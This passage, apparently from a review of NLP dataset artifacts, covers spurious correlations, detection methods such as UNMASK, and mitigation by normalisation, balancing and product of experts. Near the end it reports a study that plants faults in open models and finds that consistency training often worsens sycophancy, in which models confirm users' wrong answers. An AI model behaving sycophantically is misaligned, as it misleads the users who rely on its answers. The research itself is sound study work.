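The table compares the scores of three word pairs for the label "contradiction" in SNLI. The z values and the log-frequency score for "in the" are calculated from his figures.

| Word pair | Occurrences | Share labelled contradiction | Local mutual information | Log-frequency score | z |
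|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the | 33,127 | 42% | 3,269 | 2.2 | 33 |
| is sleeping | 3,737 | 86% | 3,097 | 7.75 | 68 |
| nobody is | 1,784 | 100% | 1,962 | 8.26 | 60 |

Each measure ranks a different pair first. The log-frequency score is the most useful for finding phrases that nearly determine the label. But Román Jaimes goes too far in calling "in the" uninformative. Its share of 42% is well above the 33% expected with three labels, and a z of 33 is too large to be due to chance. A model that adds up thousands of weak cues could still use it.

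### Comparing corpora with a sparse autoencoder

Word counts can find only features that someone decided to count. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use the latents of a sparse autoencoder as a much longer list of candidate features. They run each text through Llama 3.3 70B and record the highest activation of each of about 61,500 latents that have a written description. To compare corpora, they calculate how often each latent is active in each corpus and look at the largest differences.

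They also search for unexpected correlations within a corpus by listing pairs of latents that often occur in the same texts but have very different descriptions, which excludes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet". To test this method, they added a few machine-written texts with planted correlations, such as Croatian texts full of emojis, to 990 texts from the Pile. The method found the planted correlations. When they instead asked a language model to read the texts and list correlations, the result depended on the order of the texts.

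Some of their findings reflect where the texts came from. In the Pile, latents for questions and answers occurred with latents for software because many of the texts come from the website Stack Exchange. Latents for biography occurred with latents for categories because Wikipedia articles include category labels. They also studied the training data of the chat model Tulu 3 and found that the model had learned from it to write "I hope it is correct" in reply to math problems in a particular format.

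In fiction, the method would probably detect differences in themes and style better than differences in quotation marks. It records whether a latent is active in a text, not how often, and nearly every story contains some quotation marks. It could distinguish curly from straight marks only if separate latents respond to them. The software also accepted at most 2,048 tokens, less than half the length of an average StoryScope story.

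### Is every correlation with a single word spurious?

These tests all find correlations but don't show which are spurious. Gardner and colleagues count all of them as spurious when the task is to understand language. They argue that the meaning of a text comes from combining many pieces, each of which reveals little about the whole. Test data that reward knowledge of single words therefore overstate a model's understanding, even if every annotator worked carefully.

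In reply, Eisenstein (2022) distinguishes two properties in *Informativeness and Invariance*. A feature is informative if it helps to predict the label. The label is invariant to a feature if changing the feature doesn't change the label. Suppose 80% of the sentences about pizza in a corpus are positive. The word "pizza" is then informative, but replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change whether a sentence is positive.

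The reverse is also possible. Imagine a corpus with equal numbers of these four sentences:

- "The pizza was delicious." (positive)
- "The pizza wasn't disappointing." (positive)
- "The pizza was disappointing." (negative)
- "The pizza wasn't delicious." (negative)

Half the sentences with "delicious" are positive and half are negative, so the word alone is uninformative about sentiment, as is "wasn't". Yet changing either word reverses the sentiment. This corpus meets Gardner and colleagues' standard, but only because "wasn't delicious" appears as often as "was delicious". Eisenstein points out that such a balance becomes less likely as the grammar grows. He concludes that researchers need to know the task to find the harmful correlations, and that they should focus on features that predict the label even though changing them wouldn't change it.

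Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make a similar distinction with two probabilities:

necessity = P(replacing the feature changes the label | the text has the feature and the label)

sufficiency = P(adding the feature produces the label | the text has neither)

Joshi and colleagues call a feature irrelevant when it scores low on both necessity and sufficiency for the label. They give punctuation in a review as an example, and the name "Spielberg" in a film review also scores low on both. The word "not" in "The differential will not grow" is necessary, because without it nobody can tell whether the sentence contradicts its premise, but it isn't sufficient, since many sentences with "not" contradict nothing. A good model should ignore Spielberg's name but use "not" together with its context.

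These replies offer a better definition of a spurious feature, but Gardner and colleagues' test remains a good way to list features that might be spurious. Neither reply fits the detection of machine-written text well. The label in that task records whether a person or a machine wrote the text, so it stays the same whichever feature is later edited, including the features a detector should use.

Eisenstein mentions that when the label causes the text, one can reverse the question and ask whether a different label would have produced a different feature. For a fiction corpus, this means imagining that a machine had written the story and the file had gone through the same processing. Gemini would probably have mixed its quotation marks, so the mixture is a real sign of Gemini. Curly marks that e-book software adds to every file would have been there anyway, so they are an artifact.

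Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, tried to automate part of this judgement. For each sentence with a suspicious word, they looked for another sentence where a different word appears in a similar context. They then averaged the difference between the labels, which are 1 for positive and −1 for negative:

effect of a word = average of (label of its sentence − label of the closest match).

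In their film reviews, the phrase "it's refreshing to see a movie that" was positive, and the matching phrase with "rare" in place of "refreshing" was negative, which suggests that "refreshing" matters to the sentiment. Replacing "spielberg" with "kevin" in a similar phrase made no difference.

Good matches are often unavailable, so Wang and Culotta trained a classifier that takes as input this average and measures of how close the matches were. They trained it on 200 to 300 words that people had labelled as spurious or genuine. On four datasets of reviews and online comments, its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.82. That is accurate enough to help decide which words to inspect first, but people still need to inspect them.

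### Whether a model ignores the rest of the input

A high partial-input score shows that a model could succeed without the rest of the input, but it doesn't show that a model given the full input ignores the rest. Srikanth and Rudinger compare this to teaching a person with examples that contain accidental hints. Although a person shown only the hints has to use them, one shown the whole problem may still learn to solve it properly.

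To test this, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI. It reached 91% accuracy with both sentences and 70% with the hypothesis alone. They then chose test examples that the hypothesis-only model or a simple bag-of-words model had labelled correctly. They rewrote each example's premise to make a different label correct, but left the hypothesis unchanged. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" originally contradicted a premise that placed her in a green field. They changed the field to the Sahara, so that the hypothesis followed from the premise.

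The table shows the accuracy of the full model on these edited examples, with 50 in each cell.

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

A model that used only the hypothesis would have kept the same answer after each edit, so RoBERTa used the premise. On 300 edited examples from a related dataset, it scored about 75%. But the "they don't" in the paper's title is too strong. The average in the table is 73%, well below the 91% on ordinary examples, and the model failed on most of the examples whose label changed from neutral to entailment. Some edited examples may be harder, so the artifacts don't necessarily explain the whole difference.

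Writing such examples by hand takes a lot of work. Gardner and colleagues used a quicker test, giving a model a single word as its entire input. For each SNLI label, they used z values to pick the 50 most and 50 least associated words. ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, gave the label a probability 8 to 15 points higher for the most associated words than for the least associated. They admit that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not show how a model treats the words in context.

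Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, avoid this problem by replacing part of the input instead of deleting it. They pair a hypothesis with a randomly chosen premise, for example "The dog barked" with a hypothesis about men shuffling around. Since the two sentences are now almost certainly unrelated, the right answer is "neutral". They count only examples where the model originally gave another answer:

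attentiveness = predictions that change / all predictions that were not neutral.

They checked samples from their ten datasets by hand and found that 92% to 100% of the random pairs were unrelated. Their conclusion is less reassuring than Srikanth and Rudinger's. Whether models relied on only part of the input depended mainly on the dataset. GPT-3 became less attentive when given more solved examples, although its accuracy improved.

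A high attentiveness score doesn't rule out every shortcut. A model that answers "entailment" whenever the two sentences share many words would still score high, because it would change its answer after almost every random swap, since the new premise would rarely share those words.

### Edits to a single feature

Counterfactual edits test more specific suspicions by changing one feature and holding the rest fixed. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes two types. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't affect the label, such as a director's name in a film review, and checks whether the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should reverse the label and checks whether the prediction reverses too.

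The right test depends on the feature. Joshi and colleagues point out that an invariance test makes no sense for a necessary feature like "not", because a good model should change its answer when the word disappears. Researchers instead need texts that all contain the feature but have different labels. Such texts also differ in other ways, which complicates the test.

In the HANS test set, every hypothesis consists of words from its premise. RoBERTa-large labelled only 56.2% of the non-entailed HANS examples correctly, compared with 93.6% of non-entailed examples from ordinary MultiNLI data with a similar word overlap. Part of the failure on HANS may come from unfamiliar grammar, because HANS contains constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as certain passives.

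Quotation marks are much easier to test because a short script can convert every curly mark in a story to a straight one without changing the words. If a detector's output changes, the marks influenced it.

### UNMASK

Someone must suspect a feature before they can test it with edits. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents a system that also searches for suspect features, and applies it to BERT and RoBERTa on MultiNLI.

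A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes patterns that recur but aren't logically necessary for the task. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any example. The system then removes duplicates, has a language model correct faulty code, and merges patterns that have similar descriptions and apply to mostly the same examples. For MultiNLI, this reduced 625 proposed patterns to 172.

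Next, the system measures how strongly each pattern correlates with each label, using the odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of the label with the pattern / odds of the label without it.

The odds of contradiction were 2.86 times as high when the hypothesis contained a negation. By calculation, 53% of hypotheses with a negation were contradictions, compared with about 28% of those without one.

Checking 172 patterns against three labels takes 516 tests. Ravuru and Srivastava use the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is less strict than Bonferroni and limits the expected share of false discoveries. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, at position k, that is no larger than k/516 times the chosen limit. That result and all those before it pass. A correlation must then also hold on separate data, and after further filtering the system keeps the ten best patterns.

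At this point, UNMASK has tested only the corpus. To test a model, it first checks whether the model gives a pattern's associated label too often on examples where that label is wrong. GPT-4o then edits examples to remove the pattern while preserving their correct label. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the meaning. Failed edits go back to GPT-4o with comments. For each successful edit, the system calculates

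change = P(associated label | edited text) − P(associated label | original text).

If the average change is clearly negative, the model was using the pattern. The table shows five of the ten patterns. Its average changes are probably for BERT, since RoBERTa's change for the fourth pattern was below three points.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average change in points | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
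|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | no | no |

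BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Two models trained on the same corpus can therefore rely on different artifacts, and testing the corpus alone could not reveal this difference.

Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee that a model uses a pattern. Their RoBERTa results support this, but the BERT result in that row is weak evidence. BERT's average change there is almost as large as its change for negation, which passed. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to confirm the effect.

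They also tested UNMASK on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Both models used all ten patterns that it found. Six were mentions of groups, such as religions or ethnicities, which are a harmful basis for calling a comment toxic. The largest effect came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", but insults are real evidence of toxicity. UNMASK can show that a model relies on a pattern, but people have to judge whether that pattern is a valid reason for the label.

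On two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, the system found strong correlations between sentiment and words like "awesome" and "worst". When tested with the edits, BERT appeared to use none of the thirteen patterns common enough to test. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the correct result because the task is about sentiment words. It more likely occurred because the edits had to preserve the sentiment, so GPT-4o presumably replaced "awesome" with another positive word. BERT's answer would then stay the same even if it relied entirely on positive words.

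The code also matches exact characters, so its test for negation finds "don't" with a straight apostrophe but would miss it with a curly one. In a fiction corpus where some files use straight apostrophes and others use curly ones, the test would count fewer negations in the curly-apostrophe files, even if negation were equally common in both groups.

Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge other limits. The system can't find artifacts that can't be expressed as a true-or-false test, such as a general style. An edit can also change more than the intended pattern, and GPT-4o often removes several patterns at once, so the measured change may be larger than the effect of each pattern alone. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label.

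### A procedure for a fiction corpus

The following steps apply these methods to a corpus of human and machine stories.

1. Record the publisher, edition, file format and processing script for each story. Train a classifier on this information alone, without the text. If it separates the classes, any trace of the processing could become a cue.

2. Train a classifier on the punctuation alone. Replace every word part with "w" and keep the marks and spaces, so that `"Don't go," she said.` becomes `"w'w w," w w.` Put all stories by the same author in either the training set or the test set, and do the same for publishers where possible. Use a tokeniser that keeps spaces and distinguishes curly from straight marks.

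3. Repeat the second step with all quotation marks and apostrophes in one style. If accuracy drops from 95% to 70%, for instance, the style of the marks explains much of the first result. The remaining 70% may come from real habits, such as how much dialogue the stories contain, or from other artifacts, such as line breaks.

4. Count each mark separately and calculate z, with books rather than excerpts as the unit for the human texts. Compare the most suspicious marks with the printed page or the model's raw output to find out where they came from.

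5. Train the actual detector on the full text. Convert the quotation marks in its test stories from each class to the style of the other class, and count how many predictions change. As a control, make a similar number of small changes that should be harmless in both classes, because a detector might react to any unfamiliar input.

6. Look separately at the stories where the quotation marks point to the wrong class. A detector that does well overall but fails on these stories is probably relying on the marks. If the corpus contains too few such stories, make them with the edits from the fifth step.

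## Removing artifacts or training around them

Once tests have found an artifact, the builders of a corpus can change the texts or choose different ones. If the corpus is fixed, developers can still change how a model learns from it. Changing the data is more common, at least when people do the correcting. In eleven of the fifteen studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni surveyed, human feedback went into the training data.

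### Converting every text to one format

Normalisation rewrites all texts to the same convention, so that the format no longer differs between the classes. For a fiction corpus, a script might repair encoding errors, turn curly quotation marks and apostrophes into straight ones, and reduce repeated spaces to one. The encoding repair should come first, because a rule for replacing curly apostrophes will miss damaged ones. The script should also store accented letters consistently. An é can be a single character or an e followed by a separate accent, which look the same on screen but reach the tokeniser as different bytes.

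Converting curly quotation marks and apostrophes to straight ones is safer than the reverse because it takes no judgement. Converting straight marks to curly ones gets the apostrophe wrong in words like 'tis. These errors would appear only in files that originally had straight marks, so if most of those files belong to one class, the errors become a new artifact.

A script that removes an artifact has to run on every class, including the ones that look clean. Suppose someone deletes the spaces before punctuation marks in HC3, but only from the human answers, where Tian and colleagues noticed them. If even a few ChatGPT answers contain such a space, any answer that still has one is now certain to be machine-written.

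Running the same rule on every class isn't always enough to remove an artifact. Imagine a corpus where the human novels have curly quotation marks and apostrophes and the machine stories have straight ones. A script replaces every curly single mark with a double one to convert British dialogue to the American style. It also changes the apostrophes, so the novels now contain `Don”t`. The machine stories have no curly marks and stay the same, so a classifier can use the errors to identify the human class. Training a classifier on the punctuation alone, both before and after normalisation, would catch this mistake.

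Normalisation can't restore marks that a conversion program has lost, but dataset builders can remove those marks from all texts or discard the damaged files. Other cues may remain, as in the ISOT dataset, where removing the known leaks barely lowered the detector's score.

### When punctuation is part of the style

In fiction, some normalisation rules remove more of the author's choices than others. Straightening curly quotation marks removes almost nothing that the author chose, and replacing single marks with double ones mostly removes the publisher's house style. But a rule that puts quotation marks around the dialogue in *Ulysses* changes Joyce's text, so a study of style based on the result would partly measure the effects of the normalisation script.

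Researchers can avoid this choice by keeping both the raw text and a normalised copy. They train one model on each version and test both models on both versions. The table shows the accuracy they would find in the earlier worked example, where the quotation marks agree with the label in 95% of stories, the flashbacks agree in 80%, and normalisation makes all the quotation marks straight.

| Training text | Tested on raw text | Tested on normalised text |
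|---|---|---|
| Raw | 95% | 50% |
| Normalised | 80% | 80% |

The model trained on raw text classifies every normalised story as machine-written, because all of them now have straight marks. A real model trained on normalised text might score below 80% on raw text, since it would not have seen curly marks in training.

On this corpus, the marks raise the score from 80% to 95%. Whether that help is legitimate depends on where the marks came from. If the authors chose them, 95% may be a fair result for a study of those authors. If e-book software added them, 80% is the better estimate of how a detector will do elsewhere.

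To remove the cue, the training set needs a copy of every story with curly marks and a copy with straight marks, so that each style occurs in half the texts of both classes. Adding a straight copy of every story to the originals isn't enough. Curly marks originally occur in 95% of the human stories and 5% of the machine stories. Adding the straight copies lowers these rates to 47.5% and 2.5%, so a curly mark still multiplies the odds of a human author by 19.

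### Choosing and balancing the sources

Preventing the difference when collecting the texts is better. Suvanto and colleagues and Russell and colleagues gave each human text machine-written counterparts with similar content, so topic could reveal little about who wrote a text. The human and machine files were still produced differently. Dataset builders could reduce this difference by saving the machine stories as e-books and extracting them with the same software as the human ones, so that both classes pick up the same extraction errors.

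Adding data from more sources can create new shortcuts. *When More is Less* (2023) examines this problem with medical data from several hospitals. If a disease is common at one hospital and rare at another, a model trained on data from both can predict the disease by recognising the hospital. Similarly, if a second publisher is added to a fiction corpus and supplies mostly human stories, a model can predict that a story is human by recognising the publisher.

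When a corpus combines data from two hospitals, the usual remedy is to discard examples until the disease is equally common at both. In *When More is Less*, this often improved performance on the group of patients for whom the model did worst, but not always, partly because it left less data to train on. Balancing helped more consistently when the datasets being compared were the same size.

Balancing a corpus can discard most of its data. Suppose the worked example has 10,000 stories: 4,750 human stories with curly marks, 4,750 machine stories with straight marks, 250 human stories with straight marks, and 250 machine stories with curly marks. A balanced corpus needs equal numbers of all four, so it can keep only 250 of each, or 1,000 stories in total.

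Developers can instead keep all the stories and draw each training batch equally from the four groups, so that a rare story appears 19 times as often as a common one. *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (2022) makes a theoretical case for balanced batches. Under ideal conditions, these batches approximate a corpus without the spurious link, and the best classifier for such a corpus has the best worst-case performance across the settings the theory covers. But repeating stories adds no new information, and a large network might memorise the 500 rare ones and learn little from them about flashbacks.

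### Filtering out what a weak model can solve

Unlike rebalancing, adversarial filtering doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular feature beforehand. Dataset builders train a weak model on the corpus and remove the examples it solves easily, on the assumption that it used superficial cues.

The filter can easily remove too many stories. A weak model given only the quotation marks classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 stories above correctly. If the builders delete all of these, the marks point to the wrong class in every remaining story, and a new model can score 100% by reversing the rule. To avoid this, the builders would have to delete a few stories at a time, retrain the weak model after each round, and stop when it does no better than chance.

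Filtered datasets also tend not to stay difficult. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) compares early and later scores on six common sense or reading comprehension datasets built with adversarial filtering or similar methods.

| Dataset | Early baseline | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 59% | 86% |
| ReCoRD | 47% | 94% |
| DROP (F1) | 47 | 88 |
| HellaSWAG | 47% | 93% |
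| αNLI | 69% | 92% |
| WinoGrande | 79% | 90% |

Schwartz and Stanovsky describe an arms race in which dataset builders filter more aggressively and larger models learn subtler correlations that the filters missed. The larger models' rising scores fit this description, but scores would also rise if the models had become better at the tasks. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing models on each dataset with, for example, partial inputs or counterfactual edits.

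### Adding counterfactual examples

Builders can add examples that contradict an artifact instead of removing those that fit it. Román Jaimes did this for SNLI by collecting examples whose hypotheses contained telltale word pairs, such as "nobody is", and having GPT-5 mini change each premise as little as possible so that a different label became correct. In one example, the edit moves two boys on a trampoline indoors, which makes the hypothesis "The boys are outside" a contradiction. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked the edits, and he kept only those that both accepted.

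He started from an ELECTRA-Small model already trained on SNLI and fine-tuned it in two ways. One version used only the selected examples and their edited copies, 29,262 in all. The other added the same number of ordinary SNLI examples, randomly sampled again for each of three passes through the data. This method, which he calls dynamic balanced sampling, is meant to keep the model from forgetting the original task.

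To measure the effect, he made edited copies of 468 validation examples and computed consistency, the share of original-and-copy pairs in which the model labels both correctly.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary SNLI | Accuracy on the pairs | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 89.4% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| Counterfactual set only | 84.1% | 90.4% | 81.0% |
| With balanced sampling | 88.4% | 90.3% | 81.0% |

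Balanced sampling largely prevented forgetting, since accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell by one point instead of more than five. The gain in consistency is also very unlikely to be due to chance.

Consistency adds little information here beyond the accuracy on the pairs. A model that labels 81.6% of examples correctly and errs at random would get both members of a pair right 66.6% of the time, close to the observed 63.5%. After fine-tuning, the same calculation gives 81.5%, against an observed 81.0%. The low initial consistency therefore doesn't establish Román Jaimes's claim that the model is often right for the wrong reasons.

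The gain may also not carry over to other data. The training and test pairs came from the same editing process, with the same model writing the edits, so ELECTRA could have learned that model's habits. The process also added a new artifact, because it never changed a label to neutral. If ELECTRA can recognise an edited premise, it can rule out one of the three answers. A test on human-written examples would show how much of the gain remains.

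### Product of experts

Developers who can't repair the corpus can train a second model to absorb the artifact. In a product of experts, they first train a biased model that sees only the suspicious part of the input, such as the hypothesis or the punctuation. They then freeze it and train the main model on the full text, using the combined prediction

p(y|x) ∝ p_bias(y|x) × p_main(y|x).

The symbol ∝ means the products are rescaled to sum to 1 over the labels. Training lowers the loss of the combined prediction but updates only the main model.

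In the worked example, the biased model gives a probability of 95% to the class that the quotation marks suggest. Suppose the main model starts at 50% for every story and then learns enough about one story's plot to give the correct label 80%. If the quotation marks point to the correct label, the combined probability of that label rises from 95% to 98.7%, and the loss falls by 0.04. If they point to the wrong label, the combined probability of the correct label rises from 5% to 17.4%, and the loss falls by 1.25, about 33 times as much.

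Because the formula multiplies the two models' probabilities, it adds their log-odds. The best total on this corpus was 2.94a + 1.39c, where a stands for the quotation marks and c for the flashbacks. The biased model already supplies 2.94a, so the main model should learn 1.39c, which depends only on the flashbacks. Developers discard the biased model after training because keeping it would make every prediction depend on the quotation marks again. The main model then scores 80% on the original corpus instead of 95%, but it also scores 80% when the marks change.

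This works only if the biased model is well calibrated. If it is overconfident and gives 99% where 95% would be right, it supplies 4.60a, and the best main model becomes −1.65a + 1.39c to compensate. Used alone, that main model would always choose the opposite of what the marks suggest. The biased model also mustn't learn any real content, because the main model's learning it too would then do little to reduce the training loss.

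In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) tried to reproduce the benefits of product-of-experts training on SNLI, crediting the method to Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019). The biased model saw only the hypothesis. With product-of-experts training, the main model's accuracy fell from 89.30% to 89.10%, or about 20 more errors on 9,824 test examples, and its agreement with the biased model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. On 150 examples with negation and many shared words, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, or about six more correct answers.

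Despite its title, the paper doesn't multiply probabilities. It gives each training example a weight,

weight = 1 / (confidence^1.5 + ε),

where confidence is the highest probability that the biased model gives to any label and ε is a constant. This lowers the weight of examples where the biased model is confidently wrong, which are the ones that contradict the artifact. In the worked example, the confidence is 95% for every story, so all the weights would be equal and the method would do nothing. A weight of 1 minus the probability of the correct label would work. The 9,500 stories where the marks are right would get a total weight of 475, and so would the 500 where they are wrong.

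The paper's reported weights also don't match its formula. They are 0.27 and 2.74 for confidences of 0.91 and 0.38, a tenfold difference, but the formula gives a ratio of at most 3.7. The paper's comparison of exponents is a simulation, so it can't show that 1.5 is the best choice.

The biased model's accuracy is 57.7% in the text and 45.8% in a table. The higher figure can't be for the model in the agreement test, because if that model were right on 57.7% of examples and the main model on 89.1%, both would be right on at least 46.8%, which is more than the reported agreement of 45.00%. The 45.8% figure is possible, and the lower agreement is then a good sign, because even a perfect model would agree with the biased one 45.8% of the time. But Román Jaimes reached 61.6% from the hypothesis alone with the same architecture, so Mathew's biased model probably missed many of SNLI's artifacts,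 and the main model could still use them.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which a model can keep low while failing on every rare story. Group-robust training divides the examples into groups by label and artifact and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over models: max over groups g of (average loss in g).

In the worked example, a model that follows the quotation marks is right on every story in the two common groups and on none in the two rare ones. A model that follows the flashbacks is right on 80% of the stories in each group. Its average accuracy is lower, but its accuracy on its worst group is 80% rather than 0%, so it scores better on this objective.

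The method requires developers to know the artifact in advance and to record whether each training text contains it. This is easy for curly marks but much harder for a vague difference in style. Every group also needs enough examples to learn from. Once developers have group labels, simply rebalancing the groups may work as well. *When More is Less* reports that earlier work found rebalancing competitive with more sophisticated methods.

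Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) requires at least two sets of training texts, called environments, in which the artifact's correlation with the label differs in strength, but developers don't have to label the artifact in each text. A penalty discourages the model from using any feature whose best weight changes between environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) plants tokens that agree with the label in 70% of the examples in one environment and 90% in the other. The best weights for such a token are 0.85 and 2.20, by the formula in the worked example, whereas a content cue of constant strength has the same best weight in both environments.

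The paper also uses a natural shortcut in Amazon book reviews, where the task is to predict whether a review is helpful and helpful reviews tend to be positive. Its hardest test set contains only helpful negative reviews and unhelpful positive ones, so a model that labels every positive review helpful and every negative one unhelpful is always wrong. For fiction, publishers could serve as environments, but only if the link between quotation marks and label varied among them. If curly marks predicted human authors equally well at every publisher, IRM would have no basis for rejecting them.

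### Training on restaurant reviews with a planted correlation

A simpler approach is to tell the model about the shortcut. *Inoculation Prompting* adds instructions to the training prompts, such as "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." Other versions name food or shoe size instead. The idea resembles a product of experts, because when the prompt supplies the correlation, there is less pressure to store it in the model's weights. Developers remove the instruction at test time, but they again have to know the correlation to write it down.

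Consistency training doesn't require such knowledge. It trains a model to give similar outputs for related prompts or repeated attempts, often using the model's own answers as labels. If those answers already rely on a shortcut, the training might strengthen it. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* with several faults that they had deliberately trained into open models.

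For one of them, they selected restaurant reviews so that those mentioning ambiance were positive and the others negative. They fine-tuned seven models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 2,019 of these reviews and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. They tested how often the models still followed the planted pattern on 4,279 reviews with the opposite pattern. Before consistency training, the models followed the planted pattern 40.3% of the time on average.

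Five of the seven methods fine-tune the model on its own answers after selecting, revising or scoring them. The other two, ACT and BCT, compare a prompt that contains a biasing cue with one that doesn't. ACT makes the model's internal activations similar for both prompts, and BCT makes the model's answers similar. The first count in the table is calculated from the published totals.

| Training | Runs where reliance fell | Average change in points |
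|---|---|---|
| Own answers, 7–20 billion parameters | 57 of 123 | −0.3 |
| Own answers, 70 billion parameters | 9 of 10 | −25.5 |
| ACT | 6 of 20 | +9.5 |
| BCT | 14 of 20 | −13.2 |

Consistency training did not generally entrench the ambiance shortcut, despite the paper's title. Reliance on the shortcut fell in 86 of 173 runs. The results for ACT and BCT point in opposite directions, and neither is statistically significant. After training with either method, models averaged only 26% to 28% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%, so some of the change in reliance may come from general damage to the models. The large models did better, but all ten of their runs started from only two models.

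The entrenchment in the title refers mainly to sycophancy, here a tendency to confirm a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. Sycophancy fell in only 43 of 174 runs and usually got worse. Africa and Mani suggest that it persists because it is a coherent habit, which the models' own answers repeat in much the same form. The models followed the ambiance shortcut less regularly, in fewer than half of the test reviews. A shortcut that a model used almost every time might behave more like sycophancy, but the experiment didn't include one.

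### Can balancing remove every spurious correlation?

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that no amount of balancing can solve the problem completely. They show that Gardner and colleagues' standard, under which no single word may predict the label, isn't strict enough. For example, a training set could contain four texts: "very good" and "not bad", labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good", labelled negative. Each word occurs once with each label. A model can still memorise the word pairs, and it will then label "not very good" positive because that phrase contains "very good".

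Balancing pairs of words too, and then longer combinations, eventually destroys the task. A whole text is also a combination of words, so if every combination must occur equally often with each label, nothing in the corpus predicts the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with a function that returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They repeat each pair of inputs with an extra symbol and the opposite answer, and say that a model can then no longer learn the function. A model could still learn it by using all three symbols together, but balancing those as well would remove the remaining signal.

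Some level of balance between these extremes may remove the spurious correlations and keep the useful ones. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether such a level exists, and doubt that anyone should want it. People rely on default assumptions all the time, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy. This assumption is sometimes wrong, so by a strict standard it is spurious, but a model without it would be worse at understanding language.

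Schwartz and Stanovsky argue convincingly against balancing everything, but dataset builders rarely need to do that. Following Eisenstein's distinction, they can balance only the features that predict the label without affecting it, and leave words like "not" alone. *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* takes a similar position in mathematical form. Its balanced corpus removes the spurious link but keeps the mechanism that connects the content to the label. Neither work is a direct reply to Schwartz and Stanovsky, and both depend on a person or procedure identifying the spurious part correctly.

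Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some correlations and help models generalise. Their objection about lost knowledge hardly applies to quotation marks that come from e-book software, because the marks contain no knowledge about people or stories. Their point about combinations still applies, because balancing each mark separately doesn't remove the cue of whether the quotation marks and apostrophes match.

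"On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing" (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) recommends three alternatives to balancing: giving models more context, letting them abstain or ask when the context is insufficient, and replacing large-scale fine-tuning with prompts that contain few or no examples. A prompt without examples can't teach a model the artifacts of a particular corpus, though a prompt with a few examples still can.
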